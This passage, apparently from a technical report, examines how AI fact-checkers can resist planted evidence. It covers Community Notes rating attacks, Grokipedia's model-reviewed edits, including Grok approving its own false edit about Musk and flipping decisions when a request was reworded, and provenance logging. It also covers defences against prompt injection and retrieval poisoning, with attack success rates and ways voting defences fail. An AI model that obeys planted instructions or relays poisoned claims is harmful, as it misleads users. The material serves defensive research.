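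Timing may help such a group. The Decoder reports that a note published on Meta's system doesn't become permanent until two weeks after raters reach consensus, so a flood of negative ratings could still remove it. A fact-checker that copies notes should check their status again after this period. An approved note might have disappeared because it was wrong or because someone attacked it.

The simulated attack removed true notes but barely increased the share of unhelpful notes that got published. The main danger for a fact-checker that uses notes as evidence is therefore missing evidence, which an operator could not detect by inspecting the stored records. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the number of published notes from one viewpoint. They caution that the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint become less reliable during an attack, so the operator would need another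 way to sort the notes. Sorting by topic might be enough for a small archive.

### Grokipedia, where a model reviews the edits

An AI reviewer could remove most of the delay and labour from this process. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched in October 2025, is the largest public example. The Grok model writes the articles. Readers can select a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. The suggestion presumably enters Grok's prompt, so an attacker could plant instructions for Grok in it.

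DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite an earlier finding by Columbia University's Tow Center that the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. In their own sample of 225,496 suggestions, Grok had approved 76.5% of factual edits before reviews stopped. "Factual" refers to the type of request and doesn't mean that the edit was correct. Nobody has published the share of false edits that Grok approved, which would matter most for security.

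Thirteen accounts submitted nearly 40,000 edits, 42.6% of human requests, and the busiest submitted more than 8,000 across 4,000 pages. DiResta and Robertson describe these contributors as committed to improving the site, and heavy use alone isn't evidence of manipulation. The busiest account averaged at least 28 edits a day if it was active from the launch until the study came out in August. A cap of ten a day would have blocked most of that work, but without a cap, one dishonest user or stolen account could affect thousands of pages.

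Grok also reviewed its own suggestions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that the model had come to make more than three-quarters of all suggestions, and that it accepted two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from humans. Although Grok rejected some of its own suggestions, its review wasn't an independent check, since the same model may make the same mistake in both roles. In one case, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, the day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

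The wording of a request could change the decision. The journalist Charlie Savage found that Grokipedia's article about him described news stories and disputes that had never existed. His *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* recounts how a volunteer asked Grok to read his blog post about the errors and correct them. Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague and that Savage had published the post himself and might be trying to counter criticism.

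The volunteer then asked for a narrower change, to one false passage. It described a 30 July 2020 article about a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement and a critic's 4 August response to it. She added a Justice Department press release showing that the agreement came later that August. This time Grok deleted the passage. It also called the same blog post reliable because it came from the article's subject.

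The second request was better because it identified one claim and gave independent evidence against it, so an honest reviewer could reasonably have accepted it after rejecting the first. The reversal on the blog post is harder to defend, since the post's author and purpose hadn't changed. Techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess*, a copy of a report by The Verge, describes a similar inconsistency, where Grok rejected a suggestion as unnecessary and then accepted much the same one in different words. If rewording can change a decision, an attacker can keep resubmitting a rejected suggestion in new words, and at three minutes per decision could make 20 attempts in an hour.

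Savage's case also shows why strict rules can block honest corrections. He had to prove that something never happened, and independent sources rarely report that an invented event didn't occur. The press release helped only because the false story contained a date that he could disprove. A better rule for such cases is to ask for evidence that the event happened and remove the passage if nobody can find any.

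The edit log became unreliable before the reviews stopped. On 14 March 2026, xAI's system appears to have rewritten articles across the site. Each suggested edit was tied to a particular passage, and when the passage changed, the log relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, with a message that the highlighted section could not be found. Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although their content seems to be in the text. An auditor using this log would get the approval history wrong. A safer log would keep the original decision and add a new entry when a passage disappears.

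Decisions on suggestions stopped around 24 April. DiResta and Robertson found 13,002 suggestions still waiting, and none of the roughly 480 pages for which they could compare archived copies had changed since that date. The pending requests included a well-documented update about SpaceX's stock market flotation in June. Readers could still submit suggestions, but the site didn't tell them that reviews had stopped. An operator can catch such a failure with an alarm on the age of the oldest pending submission, and should tell contributors when reviews stop.

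Ber (2026), in *Grokipedia Reverts on Its Promise of No Human Moderation?*, gives a contributor's unverified account of what may have been an earlier, shorter delay. He says that edits on contested subjects sat in review in early March until he complained publicly, after which all of them appeared overnight. If he is right, operators should make sure that a complaint leads to a review instead of simply releasing whatever is in the queue.

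Grokipedia was active again by early October 2026. Mynet's Turkish report *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* says that Grok is rechecking the sources of many articles and processing users' edits. It cites a test by The Verge in which Grok accepted a video game's release date, while a request for a new article went into review. SpaceXAI has not explained the halt. TecnoAndroid's *Grokipedia è tornata online* reports that the site again lists recent changes and that Grok still decides which reader suggestions to accept. It is unclear what happened to the 13,002 pending suggestions. A fact-checker that retrieves Grokipedia articles should treat them as unreviewed, because approval there still means only that a model accepted the edit.

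## Recording where each record came from and using it in the verdict

In the hibiscus example, the best clue that something is wrong is that the only evidence for the claim comes from an account opened last month. That clue isn't in the note's text, so a fact-checker can use it only if the archive recorded who supplied the note and kept that information attached until the model reached a verdict.

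### What a provenance entry should contain

*PROV-DM* (2013), a general model for recording provenance from the web standards organisation W3C, describes a thing's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity could be one version of a note, an activity could be an edit or a translation, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. An archive doesn't have to adopt the format to use these categories to find what a simpler entry leaves out. For example, an entry that names only the author doesn't record that a program later translated the note.

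A minimum entry for the invented hibiscus note might look like this:

| Field | What to record | Hibiscus note |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | The account, its age, and any organisation it acts for | Volunteer account opened last month, no organisation |
| Original source | Where the information first came from, and whether anyone confirmed it | A trial at a named hospital, not confirmed |
| Time | When the contributor submitted it and when a reviewer approved it | Submitted 3 May, approved 5 May |
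| Revision | Version number, with a link to the previous version | Version 2, which added the number of patients |
| Approver | Who approved this version and what they checked | One moderator, who checked the wording but not the trial |
| Transformations | Every later change, and the person or program that made it | Translated by a program, then split into three passages |

The archive's software should fill in most of these fields, because a dishonest contributor could falsify them. But usually only the contributor can supply the original source, and that information remains unverified until a reviewer confirms it. The entry should therefore record who provided each piece of information. PROV supports this with "bundles", which are sets of provenance statements with their own provenance.

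PROV also distinguishes a quotation from a primary source, which comes from someone with direct knowledge of the subject at the time. Suppose two notes quote different newspapers that describe the same trial. If the archive records only the newspapers, the notes look independent.

Imported records need similar care. In PROV, "delegation" means that one agent acts on behalf of another and both keep some responsibility. If a partner organisation sends its volunteers' notes every night, the entry should name both the volunteer and the partner, so that the archive doesn't attribute the notes of hundreds of strangers to one trusted organisation.

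### How processing removes these details

Most retrieval systems split long records into passages. A contributor's name and source often appear only at the start or end of a record, so a passage from the middle may describe the patients in a trial without naming the contributor or source. The software can solve this by attaching the record's identifier and version number to each passage and using them to look up the full entry.

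Summaries remove details less obviously. "A new volunteer reports that a trial found" can become "a trial found", and a summary of several records may not show which sentence came from which contributor. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (*MEDIAREF*, 2026) had language models write background checks on news outlets and revise them as new evidence came in, with an instruction not to delete anything. Of the 27 checks they examined from one small model, Mistral 7B, seven had lost information from the beginning of the text. In one case, the model had replaced nine points about a television station's location, affiliation, ownership and funding with a note that they were the same as before. Provenance is therefore safer in separate database fields that no model rewrites.

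A translation can drop a word such as "reportedly", which makes a claim sound more certain. The archive should keep the original text and link the translation to it, so that a reviewer can compare them.

An embedding contains no readable author or date. The database can store these details beside the embedding, but only if the software copies them there. If a contributor corrects a record and the system doesn't recompute its embedding, the search will continue to rank the record by its old wording. Storing the record's version number with each embedding makes such mismatches easy to find.

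### Giving derived text the lowest trust level of its inputs

Even a complete history is of little use if a summary of unreliable records counts as reliable. A simple rule prevents this:

trust(derived text) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input *n*))

An archive could use three trust levels: level 1 for records nobody has reviewed, level 2 for records whose wording a reviewer has approved, and level 3 for records whose facts a reviewer has confirmed. Any record derived from others would get the lowest level among its sources. Suppose the newspaper's fact-check and the heart charity's guidance are at level 3, but the planted note is at level 2. A summary of all three gets level 2, and so does any verdict the fact-checker saves based on that summary. Without this rule, the archive might give the verdict level 3 because the operator's own system wrote it, and the planted claim would gain trust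 by passing through the fact-checker.

PROV has no trust levels of this kind, so the rule is a design choice beyond the standard. PROV also leaves open when one thing counts as derived from another. In its example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. It's hard to know which records a language model left unused, so the cautious approach is to treat everything in the prompt as an input.

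This caution can lower the trust level of many summaries. If 10% of records are at level 1 and each summary draws on ten records at random, about 65% of summaries will end up at level 1 (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An operator can avoid much of this by summarising each trust level separately. A reviewer can also raise a summary's level by confirming its facts, as long as the archive logs that as a new approval. Agreement between records shouldn't raise the level, because an attacker can submit several records that agree.

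C2PA, an industry coalition, has a standard for attaching a signed history to images, videos and documents. Each history can list the file's "ingredients", such as an earlier version, a clip within a longer video, or the prompt given to an AI system (C2PA, 2025). An archive could use a similar list to find the inputs of a summary. But C2PA also says that a file with a gap in its history can still be trusted if the signer of the latest version is trusted. That may be reasonable for a photograph from a known agency, but in a fact-checking archive it would give a planted record the reputation of the last organisation to sign it.

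### What signatures and append-only logs prove

A contributor uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the exact text of a record. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this version. A time-stamp from an independent authority shows that the signed text existed by that time, which makes the record hard to backdate.

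Neither shows that the text is true. C2PA credentials show whether the provenance information is well formed, free from tampering, and signed by someone whose certificate traces back to a recognised list. C2PA states explicitly that they don't show whether that information is "true".

An append-only log protects the history of the whole archive. In May 2025 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, announced joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use (NSA, 2025). The guidance recommends signed, append-only ledgers and detailed records of how an organisation obtained, processed and modified its data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

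One common way to build such a log is to include the previous entry's hash when computing each new one:

hash*ₙ* = H(hash*ₙ*₋₁, entry*ₙ*)

Here H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, every hash from the 40th onward changes. An insider with full access could recompute them all, so the operator should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, who would notice that the recomputed hash was different. Such a log would have preserved the original decisions that were relabelled in Grokipedia's edit log.

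The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has one for logging signed statements about products in a supply chain. The stated aim of IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026) is to improve auditability and accountability. In an earlier draft, *SCITT Architecture* (2023), the issuer signs details such as who made the statement, and the logging service countersigns details such as when it registered the statement. Because the draft lets issuers encrypt the content so that the service can't read it, registration doesn't mean that anyone has checked the facts.

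For a fact-checking archive, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Problem | Would signatures and a log reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a record after approval | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| An insider rewrites an old decision | Yes, if an outside party holds a later hash |
| A contributor backdates a record | Yes, because the log has its own time |
| A contributor invents a medical trial | No |
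| One person runs several accounts | No |
| A thief signs with a stolen key | No, until someone notices the theft |

### An experiment with source warnings

Schlichtkrull tested how much information about a source helps models. He built 60 cases, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios, and he edited them to make them plausible. In one, an investment service claimed returns of 8% to 12% a month.

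Each of 19 models played a research assistant that had found one misleading document while working on a user's task and had to decide whether to pass the information on. Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, adding a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both.

| Extra information | Lowest share of attacks passed on | Highest share | Average of the 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|
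| None | 61.7% | 98.3% | 88% |
| Fact-check | 3.3% | 76.7% | 39% |
| Source warning | 0% | 50.0% | 15% |
| Both | 0% | 31.7% | 5% |

Every model relayed fewer attacks with the source warning than with the fact-check. This is a little surprising, since the fact-check addressed the document's content directly. The warnings may have been worded more strongly.

Larger models weren't reliably better. With a source warning, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 relayed 50% of the attacks, compared with 5% for the 4-billion-parameter version. General advice to be sceptical made only a small difference to Grok 3. The instructions xAI published for the version of the model on X reduced the share of attacks it relayed from 91.7% to 65.0%. When Schlichtkrull removed the lines about not trusting sources blindly, the share rose only to 70.0%.

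Schlichtkrull supplied an accurate warning in every case, so the test shows what good provenance could achieve but not how easy it is to obtain. The fact-checks he supplied were also better than a system would normally produce. By his account, the best automated fact-checkers at the time judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly.

Another limit is that all 60 documents were attacks, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Several Llama models passed nothing on once they saw a warning, but the test can't show whether they judged the sources well or would have rejected honest documents too. A fairer test would include honest documents with accurate descriptions of their sources, some of them unflattering.

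### How hard it is to get an accurate warning

Nichols and colleagues measured how well models write such descriptions. They collected 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets and had eight models write a background check on each outlet, with and without the documents. They compared the models' checks with those by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organisation that rates news sources.

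The models' checks reproduced only 24% to 30% of the facts in the volunteers' versions and contradicted another 5% to 11%. Access to the documents raised the share reproduced by at most three percentage points. These scores may somewhat understate the models' performance, since a generated check could contain accurate information that the volunteers left out. Still, warnings as reliable as Schlichtkrull's would be hard to produce automatically, and probably harder to produce about individual contributors, since the web often contains nothing about them.

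The archive's provenance entry is a better starting point. The operator already knows how old the account is and what the moderator checked, so no model needs to infer them. For the hibiscus note, the software could add a short label: "Volunteer account, one month old. A moderator checked the wording but did not confirm the trial."

The software should write this label from the database and place it outside the contributor's text. Otherwise a contributor could begin a note by falsely claiming that a health ministry had approved it. The label should give a category that the operator has verified, such as "hospital" or "volunteer", rather than the account's chosen name, because a contributor could name an account after a hospital. It should also leave out popularity, because Schuster and colleagues found that models give more weight to social-media accounts with more followers and newspapers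 with larger circulations, and an attacker can buy followers.

### Counting origins instead of records

Provenance also shows whether several records are independent. Suppose the search returns ten records on whether hibiscus tea can replace blood-pressure tablets. One account planted five of them, all describing the invented trial. The other five are honest and come from four publishers: two from a newspaper and one each from a heart charity, a hospital and a medicines regulator.

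| Method of counting | Supporting the claim | Refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| By record | 5 | 5 |
| By account or publisher | 1 | 4 |
| By account or publisher, after the attacker spreads the records over five accounts | 5 | 4 |
| By original source, if the five accounts all cite the same trial | 1 | 4 |
| By original source, if each account cites a different invented trial | 5 | 4 |
| With all unverified accounts treated as one origin | 1 | 4 |

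Grouping by account turns a tie into a clear majority for the honest evidence, but the attacker needs only four more accounts to get ahead. Grouping by original source is harder to defeat because the attacker has to invent five separate trials, though a language model makes that easy. The last method works against any number of false accounts, but it also counts fifty honest volunteers as one. It probably suits medical claims better than, say, reports of flooding, where many residents may have seen the same event independently.

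Grouping records by original source can also merge honest evidence. If all four publishers rely on the same clinical guideline, a count by original source gives one on each side. This accurately measures independent research but hides that four organisations considered the guideline reliable. The archive should keep both the publisher count and the source count, and show what each measures. Whether either should decide the verdict depends on the voting rule.

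Experiments by Schuster and colleagues suggest that the software should group the evidence before the model reads it. Repetition can make models prefer a less credible source. When a social-media claim that contradicted a government source appeared twice under different accounts, the probability shifted by an average of about 34 percentage points. When the claim appeared twice under the same account, the shift was still about 30 points. But when the researchers merged the duplicates into one entry that named both accounts, the shift fell to about six points, and the models continued to favour the government source.

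Telling models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original preference. Additional training worked better, and in one small model it reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% when combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. Merging duplicates is simpler for an operator, but the duplicates in these experiments were identical tables. Real planted records can word the same false claim differently, so software that looks only for matching text would miss many of them.

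### When a trusted account or publisher goes wrong

An attacker who takes over a trusted account gets its history and its signing key, so the attacker's new records will have valid signatures, and any trust level based on the account's reputation will be wrong. Schlichtkrull notes that fraudsters also build trust to exploit it later, so a long record of good contributions doesn't rule out an attack. These are good reasons to base trust levels on what a reviewer checked about each record, and to use the account's history only as additional information.

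Good provenance at least limits the damage after an attack. If someone steals a hospital's account on 3 March and the hospital notices on 20 March, the operator can revoke the key, quarantine everything submitted since 3 March, and keep the earlier records. The operator has to use the submission times in the log, because the thief could put any date in a record. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the operator has to choose an earlier cutoff and recheck more honest records.

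A reputable publisher can also repeat a planted claim. If a reporter at the newspaper read the false hibiscus note and wrote about the trial, a search would return two sources that appear independent. The system should group the article with the note if the article names the archive as its source. If the reporter confirmed the trial with someone at the hospital, the article contains new evidence and should have its own group.

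Many articles don't name their sources, so the entry will often have to be "unknown", though dates and details can help identify the source. If the newspaper published its story after the note appeared and gave the same unusual number of patients, a reviewer should suspect that the newspaper copied the note. The system can still use the article but shouldn't count it as confirmation until someone has checked.

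A contributor can also do the reverse and add the newspaper's article to the archive as a source for the original note. The claim then seems to have outside support, even though the article got it from the note. The submission times in the log would show that the note came first.

### Anonymous, small and new sources

Some honest contributors need to hide their identity, such as a nurse who reports that her hospital is concealing infections. C2PA's *Content Credentials* strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain provenance data is included. An archive can offer similar protection by giving the contributor a random identifier and either keeping her name in a separate database that few people can open or not keeping her name at all.

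Her name should never enter an append-only log, because it would be difficult to delete later. Hashing the name would protect her poorly, because anyone with a staff list could hash every name on it and look for a match. Exact submission times may also identify her if the hospital knows who was on duty, so the public version of the entry could give only the week.

A reviewer can verify that she works at the hospital and record that fact without her name. The label might then read: "Hospital employee, identity known to a reviewer. The infection figures have not been confirmed." The reviewer takes on some of the responsibility, so the operator should keep the reviewer's name. A dishonest reviewer could invent a witness, so a second reviewer should confirm the identity in serious cases.

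Small outlets have the opposite problem, since they are willing to be identified but nobody has written much about them. In the study by Nichols and colleagues, people rated a sample of the generated checks from 0 to 3 for how well they informed a reader about the source's credibility. Of the checks on the 34 local news outlets in the sample, 71% scored 1 or lower. The check on *The Jackson Sun* contained little more than general remarks about local papers and a statement that there was no public record of the paper failing a fact-check, which may mean only that nobody had checked it.

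A system that treats missing information as a warning would discount such a newspaper's report even of a council meeting that only its reporter attended. Schlichtkrull raises a related concern about bias, citing research in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than those from female sources. A model that learns from such judgements could repeat the bias while appearing to assess reliability.

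To reduce this risk, the label should distinguish "we have no information about this source" from "this source has published false reports". New contributors should also be able to reach the highest trust level by supplying evidence a reviewer can check, such as a recording of the council meeting. Operators can test for bias by comparing how often the system discounts accurate records from new sources and from established ones.

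## Reaching a verdict when some evidence may be planted

Access rules and provenance reduce the number of planted records that reach the model, but an operator should assume a few will get through. Their effect depends on how the system reads the evidence and how much agreement it requires before reaching a verdict.

### Stopping planted instructions

The simplest defence is to mark the evidence as data. The software puts each record between delimiters, and the operator instructs the model to treat the text inside them as evidence to assess, not as instructions to follow. The software also has to strip the delimiters from contributors' text. Otherwise, a contributor could make a record appear to end early, so that the rest of it looks like the operator's text. The defence still fails if the model follows instructions inside the delimiters.

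Developers can train a model not to follow instructions planted in the evidence it reads. Ahmed and colleagues describe two approaches. One fine-tunes the model on an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank any in less trusted text. The other, StruQ, uses delimiters and special markers to show where each piece of text came from, and works less reliably on models that haven't been trained with them. Operators who rent a commercial model usually can't do this training themselves, so they depend on the developer's.

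Ahmed and colleagues built a defence that needs no retraining. It screens the user's input, ranks each part of the prompt by its source so that retrieved text can't override the operator, and checks the output. On 5,080 harmless and hostile samples, it reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single-layer defence left it at about 39%. It also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples, a high rate for an archive where attacks are rare. These 2026 results come from older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B) and combine direct attacks by users with attacks through documents, so they are only a rough guide to what a fact-checker could expect today.

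Operators can also limit what the model that reads the evidence can do. They can give it no tools, so it can't search, send messages or change the knowledge base. They can also require a fixed form of output, such as one of three verdicts and a record number, and have ordinary software reject anything else. A planted instruction that the model follows then can't leak private data or create records, but it can still change the verdict, because "supported" is a valid output.

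*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter separation. One model reads the raw records and turns each factual assertion into a short card with fixed fields, such as the claim and its source. A second model compares the cards, a third decides whether they are enough to support an answer, and a fourth writes the answer from the approved cards alone. The fourth model never sees a contributor's own text, so an instruction in a record cannot reach it directly.

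None of these measures stops a planted falsehood, because it contains no instruction. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a sentence claiming that research shows the herb coltsfoot supports sleep becomes a card stating that coltsfoot supports sleep. The card drops the persuasive wording but keeps the claim. The invented hibiscus trial would get through in the same way.

### Judging each record separately

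When a model reads all the records together, one planted record can change how it interprets the others, for example by calling them outdated. One remedy is to have the model judge the claim against each record separately and then combine the results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces this "isolate-then-aggregate" approach in a design named RobustRAG. When the answer must be one of a few fixed options, as in most fact-checking, the approach amounts to a majority vote.

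Separate judgement limits what a planted record can do. Suppose the system retrieves *k* records, and the model's judgements give *a* votes for "refuted" and *b* for "supported". The margin is *a* − *b*. If an attacker replaces one record, the worst case is that a vote for "refuted" disappears and a vote for "supported" takes its place. The margin then shrinks by two. Replacing *m* records can therefore reduce it by at most 2*m*, and the verdict is safe if:

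*a* − *b* > 2*m*

If "refuted" leads by eight votes to one, its margin is seven. Three replacements can reduce that margin by six, and "refuted" still wins by five votes to four. A fourth would make it lose by four votes to five.

The bound also applies to the votes after any attack, which are the only votes an operator sees. If the count is eight to one and at most three of the records are planted, replacing the planted records with honest ones wouldn't change the winner. This doesn't prove that the winner is correct, since honest records can be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the operator's estimate of *m*, which the operator can't get from the votes.

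The 2*m* bound assumes that the attacker can replace any record. New records can only push out the lowest-ranked ones, so Xiang and colleagues use a more precise test. They remove the *m* lowest-ranked honest records and check whether the winner still leads by more than *m* votes. Suppose the search returns twelve records. Eight are votes for "refuted", one is a vote for "supported", and the three lowest-ranked don't settle the claim. Three planted votes for "supported" would displace those three, and "refuted" would still win eight to four.

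In tests on multiple-choice questions, the system retrieved ten passages and the attacker controlled one. With a small Llama 2 model and no attack, judging each passage separately was 78% accurate, compared with 79% for reading them all together, and took 1.6 times as long. The method guaranteed the right answer to 69% of questions, whatever the attacker wrote in that one passage. In a related test where the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, it could not guarantee the right answer to any question.

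### Why voting can help the attacker

Wu and colleagues tried voting as a defence against their own attack, and it made the attack more successful on all four datasets. The table shows the share of verdicts that the attack changed. The other two defences, described below, group the passages first.

| Dataset | No defence | Vote by passage | Vote by group | Consolidate, then select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
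| FEVER | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
| SciFact | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

These results are consistent with the bound. The figures without a defence match those for GPT-4o when five of the ten passages were planted, so the defence tests probably used the same proportions. With *m* = 5, the honest margin would have to exceed ten for the bound to apply, which is impossible with ten votes.

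But the bound doesn't explain why voting did worse than no defence. This probably happened because many honest passages don't settle a claim by themselves. An accurate, relevant passage may still give the model no grounds for "supported" or "refuted", while an attacker writes every planted passage to give a clear verdict. If two of the five honest passages refute the claim and three are noncommittal, the five planted ones win by five votes to two.

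The hibiscus example has the same weakness with just one planted record. If each record is judged separately, the newspaper's fact-check refutes the claim. The wiki passage reports that no trial tested the tea as a replacement, and the crowd-written note comments only on a missing source, so both would probably count as "not enough information". A strict model might label the charity's advice to see a doctor the same way. The planted trial would then tie with the newspaper at one vote each, and a second planted record could turn the verdict in the claim's favor.

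A model that reads all the passages together could notice that the wiki passage casts doubt on the planted trial, but voting loses such connections. Xiang and colleagues' method can put several passages in each group to recover some of them, but this leaves fewer votes and weakens the guarantee. In one test, using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy.

Tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs when less than half the evidence is planted. They planted one document per question and retrieved ten. Across five datasets, RobustRAG reduced the attack's average success rate from 27.5% to 14.3%, but on the scientific claims in SciFact the attack still succeeded 44% of the time. Many SciFact claims have only one relevant abstract, so there may have been little genuine evidence to outvote the planted document.

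Operators who use voting should therefore count only the records that settle the claim, and compare that number with the number of planted records they want to withstand. Ten retrieved records offer little protection if nine of them do not settle the claim.

### Grouping, filters and repeated searches

Wu and colleagues got better results by grouping the passages before the vote. Their software sorted the ten passages into three groups by similarity, and the model gave one verdict for each group. This probably helped because similar planted passages tended to fall into the same group and so shared one vote. The attack still changed between 43% and 54% of verdicts, and an attacker who varied the wording might change more. Grouping by origin, described in the previous section, is harder to defeat by rewording.

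"Consolidate, then select" also uses the model's own knowledge. The model writes its own passage about the claim, sorts it and the retrieved passages into groups, gives each group a verdict and a confidence score, and chooses the group with the highest score. This worked best on FEVER, where many claims concern well-known facts, and worst on SciFact, perhaps because the model had less knowledge of specialised research.

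Several filters failed almost completely. A fake-news classifier labelled nearly all the planted passages as real news. The researchers had not retrained it on planted passages, so a retrained version might do better, at least until attackers changed their style.

A perplexity filter, which flags unnatural wording, did worse than chance because the planted passages read more naturally than the honest ones. It scored 0.23 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reversed filter that rejects the most natural text would have scored 0.77 on these passages, but it would also have removed well-edited honest records, and an attacker could avoid it by writing less smoothly.

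The last filter looked for passages that shared few words with the rest. The planted passages overlapped with one another at least as much as the honest ones did, so they did not stand out.

Wu and colleagues also tested agents that search, read the results, and decide whether to search again. The attack succeeded on 37% to 65% of claims, depending on the dataset, with one planted passage per claim, and on 88% to 94% with five. The searches retrieved nearly all the planted passages, and the agents tended to give a definite verdict even when the evidence conflicted.

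This seems to conflict with Korn, whose agentic design roughly halved the success of an attack compared with a simple search. But Korn planted only one passage per question. When an attacker plants several, further searches can turn up more of them as well as more genuine passages. Repeated searching therefore helps only if it reaches sources the attacker can't write to.

### Checking claims against one another

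The second model in the design by Yu and colleagues looks for claims that affect the answer a great deal but have little support. It gives each card a risk score:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes when the card is removed. Support is the share of cards on the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The system rejects a card with a score above 0.65.

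Suppose the hibiscus trial has an influence of 0.9. If no other card supports it, its risk is also 0.9 and the system rejects it. If two of three other cards agree with it, the risk falls to 0.3 and the card passes. An attacker can arrange this by planting records that support one another, and in the study's tests such records got past the check 70.3% of the time. The system would also reject a genuine discovery that only one document reports, since its risk would be 0.9 too.

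Attacks using a single planted document succeeded against the full system only 2.1% of the time on average. Some of this was due to refusals, since the system declined 40% of questions even when nothing was planted. But refusing 40% of questions at random would have lowered the rate only from 27.5% to about 16.5%. The comparison between cards seems to matter most. In a separate test without it, the attack succeeded on 25% to 57% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 3% to 9% for the full system.

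Asking a model to notice contradictions was much less effective. On two of the datasets, an instruction to look for conflicts and ignore suspicious text reduced the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes noted a contradiction while reasoning but still gave the attacker's answer. A fact-checker should therefore enforce its response to conflicting evidence in ordinary software outside the model.

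Agreement between models is also weak protection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of a layered defence, found that a panel of models agreed more as its accuracy fell, and agreed most where the attack succeeded 99% of the time. This was presumably because the same planted evidence had misled them all.

### A rule for returning a verdict

The evidence supports a cautious rule, although nobody appears to have tested this exact combination:

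1. Return "supported" or "refuted" only if at least two independent, approved sources settle the claim the same way and no approved source disagrees. "Approved" means that a reviewer has confirmed the facts, not just the wording.
2. Let low-trust records prompt a search, but never count them towards the verdict.
3. Return "not enough information" if approved sources conflict or too few of them settle the claim, and tell the reader which of these happened.
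4. Send high-stakes cases to a person. These include claims about medical treatment, voting and alleged crimes, and any verdict that would reverse one a person has already published.

Under this rule, the hibiscus note would prompt a search for the trial. If the search found the trial, a reviewer could approve that source. Otherwise the note would not affect the verdict. The new search should add to the existing evidence instead of replacing it. The system in *TriShieldRAG* searched again when it flagged something as suspicious, and it threw out good evidence more often when there was no attack than when there was one.

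If approved honest sources settle the claim, an attacker who gets two records through approval can create a conflict but can't cause a false verdict. The rule is weaker for a new rumour that no honest source has covered, because two approved falsehoods from apparently independent sources would be enough to produce a false verdict. The operator could require a third source for such claims or have a person review them.

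Conflicts in the evidence are hard to detect. *RAGStress* (2026), which tested five models on deliberately damaged knowledge bases, found that false facts and contradictions did far more harm than numerical typos or irrelevant text. Moderate contradictions could also do more harm than obvious ones. A check that catches only direct denials would probably miss a planted record that agrees with most of the honest evidence but changes one detail. It is safer to compare specific facts, such as dates, quantities and the people studied.

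An operator can't rely on the model to abstain when evidence may be planted. When Wu and colleagues planted one of the five passages for each FEVER claim, GPT-4o reversed 43 of 100 verdicts and changed only four to "not enough information".

### The cost in coverage and delay

The results from Yu and colleagues give some idea of what caution costs when there is no attack:

| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
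|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | About 53% | About 47% | 0% |
| Separated models | About 49% | About 11% | 40% |

The cautious system gave slightly fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. This is better for a fact-checker, since a confident wrong verdict usually does more harm than no verdict. But the tests used only 50 questions per dataset, and a language model graded the answers. The share of questions answered also ranged from 40% on questions that require several facts to 79% on ordinary web searches.

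The delay depends on how many claims need human review. Suppose a service checks 500 claims a day and can't settle 40% of them automatically. At 15 minutes each, those 200 claims would take 50 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about seven full-time reviewers. Few organisations could afford this, so most would have to review the claims with the widest reach or the most serious consequences and leave the rest unresolved.

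Under this rule, the system would also withhold some verdicts that seem obvious. In the hibiscus case, the newspaper clearly refutes the claim, but the charity's guidance may not count as a second refutation. A reviewer could probably confirm the verdict in a few minutes. Until then, the system could report that a newspaper has refuted a nearly identical claim, with a link, without presenting this as its own verdict.

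Human reviewers may still miss planted evidence. They need the original records and their provenance, because the model's summary may repeat the attacker's argument. The studies discussed here tested automated defences and did not measure how many planted falsehoods a reviewer would catch.

### How an attacker could exploit abstention

Someone spreading a false claim may only need to prevent a verdict of "refuted", which is usually easier than reversing it to "supported". The table shows how much easier in the voting example, which starts with eight votes for "refuted" and one for "supported" and assumes that each planted record replaces one that refutes the claim. The last column shows a stricter system that returns a verdict only if one side leads by at least five votes.

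| Planted records | Refuted–supported | Simple majority | Lead of at least five required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8–1 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 1 | 7–2 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 2 | 6–3 | Refuted | Not enough information |
| 3 | 5–4 | Refuted | Not enough information |
| 4 | 4–5 | Supported | Not enough information |
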